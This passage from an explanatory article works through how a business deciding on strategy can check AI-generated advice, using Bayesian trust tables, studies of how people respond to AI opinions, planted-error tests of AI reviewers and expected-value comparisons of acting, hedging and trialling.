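| Chance before any check | 70% | 15% | 15% |
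| Passes a framing check | 95% | 40% | 90% |
| A second model agrees | 85% | 15% | 80% |

To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply down each column. The next table does this for 1,000 pieces of advice. Its last column shows how much someone would trust the advice if they lumped all errors together, using the averages for wrong advice (65% for the framing check and 47.5% for each agreement) and treating every result as independent.

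| Advice that has passed | Right | Model-specific error | Shared error | Trust | Trust if errors are lumped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 700 | 150 | 150 | 70% | 70% |
| The framing check | 665 | 60 | 135 | 77% | 77% |
| And one model agrees | 565 | 9 | 108 | 83% | 86% |
| And two agree | 480 | 1 | 86 | 85% | 92% |
| And three agree | 408 | 0 | 69 | 85% | 95% |
| And four agree | 347 | 0 | 55 | 86% | 97% |

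The two kinds of trust diverge because each check changes the mix of errors that remain. The framing check removes most of the model-specific errors, so shared errors make up more than two thirds of the wrong advice that reaches the second model. That model exposes 40% of it, the next exposes 25% of what is left, and the two after that expose about 20% each. Each of them also disagrees with 15% of the right advice. Nearly all the remaining risk is then shared error, and reaching 95% trust would take 23 agreeing models.

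Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that models agree independently once we know which kind of error they face, and that they agree with right advice slightly more often than with a shared error. If the shared error is a fashionable strategy that other models endorse 95% of the time, one agreeing model raises trust to 80%, but four lower it to 76%, just below its level after the framing check.

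*Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) describes the same reversal in a model of police line-ups. A witness normally picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But 1% of line-ups are biased, for example because the suspect looks conspicuous, and in those, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, three witnesses who all pick the suspect raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. It never reaches 95%, because further unanimous witnesses lower it by making a biased line-up more likely.

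A check that doesn't depend on a language model can raise trust more than another agreeing model can. Suppose the owners look up how quickly local rivals copied past designs, and the figure supports the recommendation 90% of the time when the advice is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong in either way. After the framing check and one agreeing model, a supportive figure raises trust from 83% to 92%. It would take about 13 agreeing models to get the same result.

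### How people respond to AI opinions

The owners may not follow this arithmetic even if they know it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Modulo Research and presented at the AI conference AAAI, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the answers were usually but not always right; in fact, 75% were correct.

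After the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written for checking its answer. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%. Neither did better than someone who accepted every answer. Where GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The owners should therefore write some of the questions themselves rather than rely only on the adviser's.

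An earlier study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), was more encouraging. It found that people chatting with an unreliable model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On factual questions, people who got the right answer had sent fewer messages on average than those who didn't (4.5 against 5.6), and people who sent none did best. Harder questions may simply take longer, but the pattern also fits people answering what they knew and deferring to the model on everything else. That strategy can beat both the person and the model alone, even if the person catches none of the model's errors on subjects they don't know.

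People can learn which adviser to trust if they find out who was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with an AI that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. With feedback after each conversation, people came to trust the AI arguing for right answers 67% of the time and the one arguing for wrong answers 21%. Without feedback, which is the situation of anyone whose advice cannot be checked, they trusted them 38% and 48% of the time, respectively.

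When several advisers agree, the pressure to follow them grows. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked people to make predictions about strangers, then showed them advice from one, three or five AIs and let them change their answers. Each AI was a simple prediction program that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations for its advice. Three advisers led to better decisions than one in two of the three tasks, and five brought no further gain. The table shows how often people kept their own right answer when most of a panel of three was wrong.

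| Prediction | All three wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Wanting a second date | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenter made people much less likely to abandon a right answer. When a panel of five split three to two, people became less confident and their predictions didn't improve. Unanimous panels were usually right in these tasks, so following them often helped, but nobody knows whether following them helps with strategic advice.

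Disagreement can also make people reject good advice. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge film reviews with an AI's help. When a second opinion always appeared, people accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes but rejected more of its right answers, and their accuracy didn't improve. This held whether the second opinion was presented as coming from a person or another AI.

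In another experiment, people could choose when to see a second opinion. Those who asked for one accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes without rejecting more of its right answers, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. Asking only when in doubt might save time on small decisions, but it is riskier for large ones, because the owners may never doubt a fashionable recommendation.

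The order in which the owners read the material may matter as much as how many models they ask. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared ten kinds of AI help for people checking facts. Showing the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made people rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, though this benefit disappeared as people gained practice. The owners could have someone else collect the evidence each model cites, then read that evidence before they read the recommendations.

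### When the models disagree

Suppose the recommendation passes the framing check, but the second model then recommends low prices. With the same numbers, trust falls from 77% to 56%, and the chance of a model-specific error rises from 7% to 29%.

The owners could ask a third model and go with the majority, but if it agrees with the first, trust recovers only to 74%, which is lower than before they consulted another model. The chance of a shared error has also risen to 19%, and if there is one, the dissenting model may be the only one that detected it.

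It is more useful to find the premise on which the two answers differ. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) contains a prompt for this. With this prompt, a model writes a debate between a forecaster who thinks an event is likely and one who thinks it is unlikely. Over three or four exchanges, they become more specific about where they disagree. The model then states each source of disagreement as a neutral question with two contradictory answers. For the furniture maker, one such question might be "Will a rival sell similar kitchens within a year?"

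The owners should paste in both models' reasons, because otherwise the model may invent a plausible dispute unrelated to the real one. They should do this even when they like one of the conclusions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less closely.

Then they need to know whether anyone can verify the premise, and often nobody can. *Why They Disagree* (2025) broke down disagreements about whether AI threatens human existence. Factual claims made up 39% of all premises but only 19% of the roots of disagreement. Forecasts made up 26% of the roots, and beliefs about cause and effect made up 40%. Business disputes may have more facts at their root, but the owners should expect some premises they can't look up.

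The owners' next step depends on the kind of premise the models disagree about. They can look up how long rivals took to copy earlier designs. If the models disagree about whether showing a distinctive kitchen brings in more customers, the owners can show one and count enquiries. A forecast about 2029 may imply something about next spring, which the owners can wait and check. If the models disagree only because one gives more weight to keeping jobs, the owners have to decide how much keeping jobs matters to them.

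There is some evidence that looking for assumptions helps people find mistakes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people who saw the assumptions behind an AI's plan judged its errors more accurately than people who saw what-if questions. They did slightly better than people who saw neither, but that difference was not statistically significant.

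### Testing the checks with planted errors

The worked example depends on how often wrong advice passes each check. The owners can't measure that on the advice itself, but they can put known errors into other documents and count how many each check finds.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, and the worst found 30. Running the same model three times found no new errors. The general-purpose models together found 91, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A reviewer of the furniture maker's plan could also miss a cost that the plan never mentions, so the owners should keep their own list of costs and check the plan against it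 line by line.

A checker should be judged on its false alarms as well as the errors it finds. GPT-5.5 found 71 planted errors but made 512 comments, and Litvak didn't measure how many of the other comments were justified. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in astrophysics and machine learning papers and had AI systems review both the altered papers and clean copies. The best systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Given the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found.

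The owners could prepare 20 short business plans, each in a sound version and one with a planted error. Suppose the second model objects to 14 of the flawed plans and four of the sound ones. It passes 80% of the sound plans and 30% of the flawed ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. The estimate is rough with so few plans, but the test would reveal a reviewer that approves nearly everything.

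Planted errors are usually ones that somebody could think of, so testing with them reveals little about shared misconceptions. For those, the owners need past cases in which the fashionable advice failed, such as a trend that the trade press recommended and customers ignored. They should change the names and dates, because a model's training data may include the outcome of a famous case.

People who check AI advice may also benefit from planted errors. Airport security systems project images of fake weapons into scans of real bags, partly to measure how well screeners do. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that such tests can also improve the search. People looking for a rare letter T among similar shapes missed it less often when the researchers added screens that contained one. The benefit was largely limited to targets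 that resembled the planted ones. An employee who reads AI reports every week and hardly ever finds a mistake may similarly stop looking, though the study did not test people reading reports.

People can also screen an AI reviewer's objections. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's AI critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers, but also invented some. People working with the critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone and reported fewer invented ones.

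### Acting, hedging and waiting

How much trust is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. If the company gains $G$ when the advice is right and loses $L$ when it is wrong, acting beats doing nothing only if trust exceeds

$$\frac{L}{G+L}$$

Suppose a full switch to distinctive kitchens would earn $200,000 if the advice is right and lose $1.8 million if it is wrong, because the company would have to scrap its old production line. The owners would then need 90% trust in the advice for the switch to break even. They could hedge by keeping the old line running alongside the new one, which would reduce both the possible gain and the possible loss. Or they could run a trial in one showroom for $30,000 and switch only if it succeeds. Say the trial succeeds 90% of the time if the advice is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. The table shows average results at 83% trust, the level after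 the framing check and one agreeing model.

| Option | If the advice is right | If it is wrong | Trust needed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch now | +$200,000 | −$1,800,000 | 90% | −$143,000 |
| Keep both lines | +$120,000 | −$500,000 | 81% | +$14,000 |
| Trial first | +$150,000 | −$390,000 | 72% | +$57,000 |
| Change nothing | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

The trial is the best option because the owners can stop if it fails, and because customers' reactions can expose an error that every model shares. An owner who consulted four models and believed the 97% figure would switch at once, expecting to gain $144,000. At the correct figure of 86%, switching at once loses $75,000 on average.

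Abstaining, which means not acting on the advice at all, makes sense when trust is below every threshold or when the owners haven't agreed what counts as success. It avoids losses only if the company can safely continue as it is. If the company is losing money, "change nothing" needs its own row in the table of losses.

Low confidence is a reason to abstain only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. It gives no warning of self-consistent errors. Jain and colleagues had people decide the 280 of 1,918 cases in which the AI was least confident. People were right on 71.3% of those and the AI on 60.5%, so overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried this on a wider range of questions and gained only 0.4 percentage points, partly because the model was about as confident when it was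 wrong as when it was right.

The same figures can be used to estimate what the checks are worth. At the original 70% trust, every option except changing nothing is expected to lose money. With the framing check alone, the owners would run the trial in the 86% of cases that pass, which makes the check worth about $24,000 on average. Adding a second model raises that to $39,000. The full set of checks takes about 110 short sessions, mostly of the owners' time, so it wouldn't be justified for a decision worth a few hundred dollars.

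More checks can also make the decision worse, because each one sometimes rejects good advice. Five independent checks that each reject 5% of correct advice would together reject 23% of it. People already tend to err in this direction in some settings. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. If the furniture maker's owners refused to run the trial unless four other models all agreed, they would turn down half of the correct recommendations, and the value of checking would fall from $39,000 to about $30,000.
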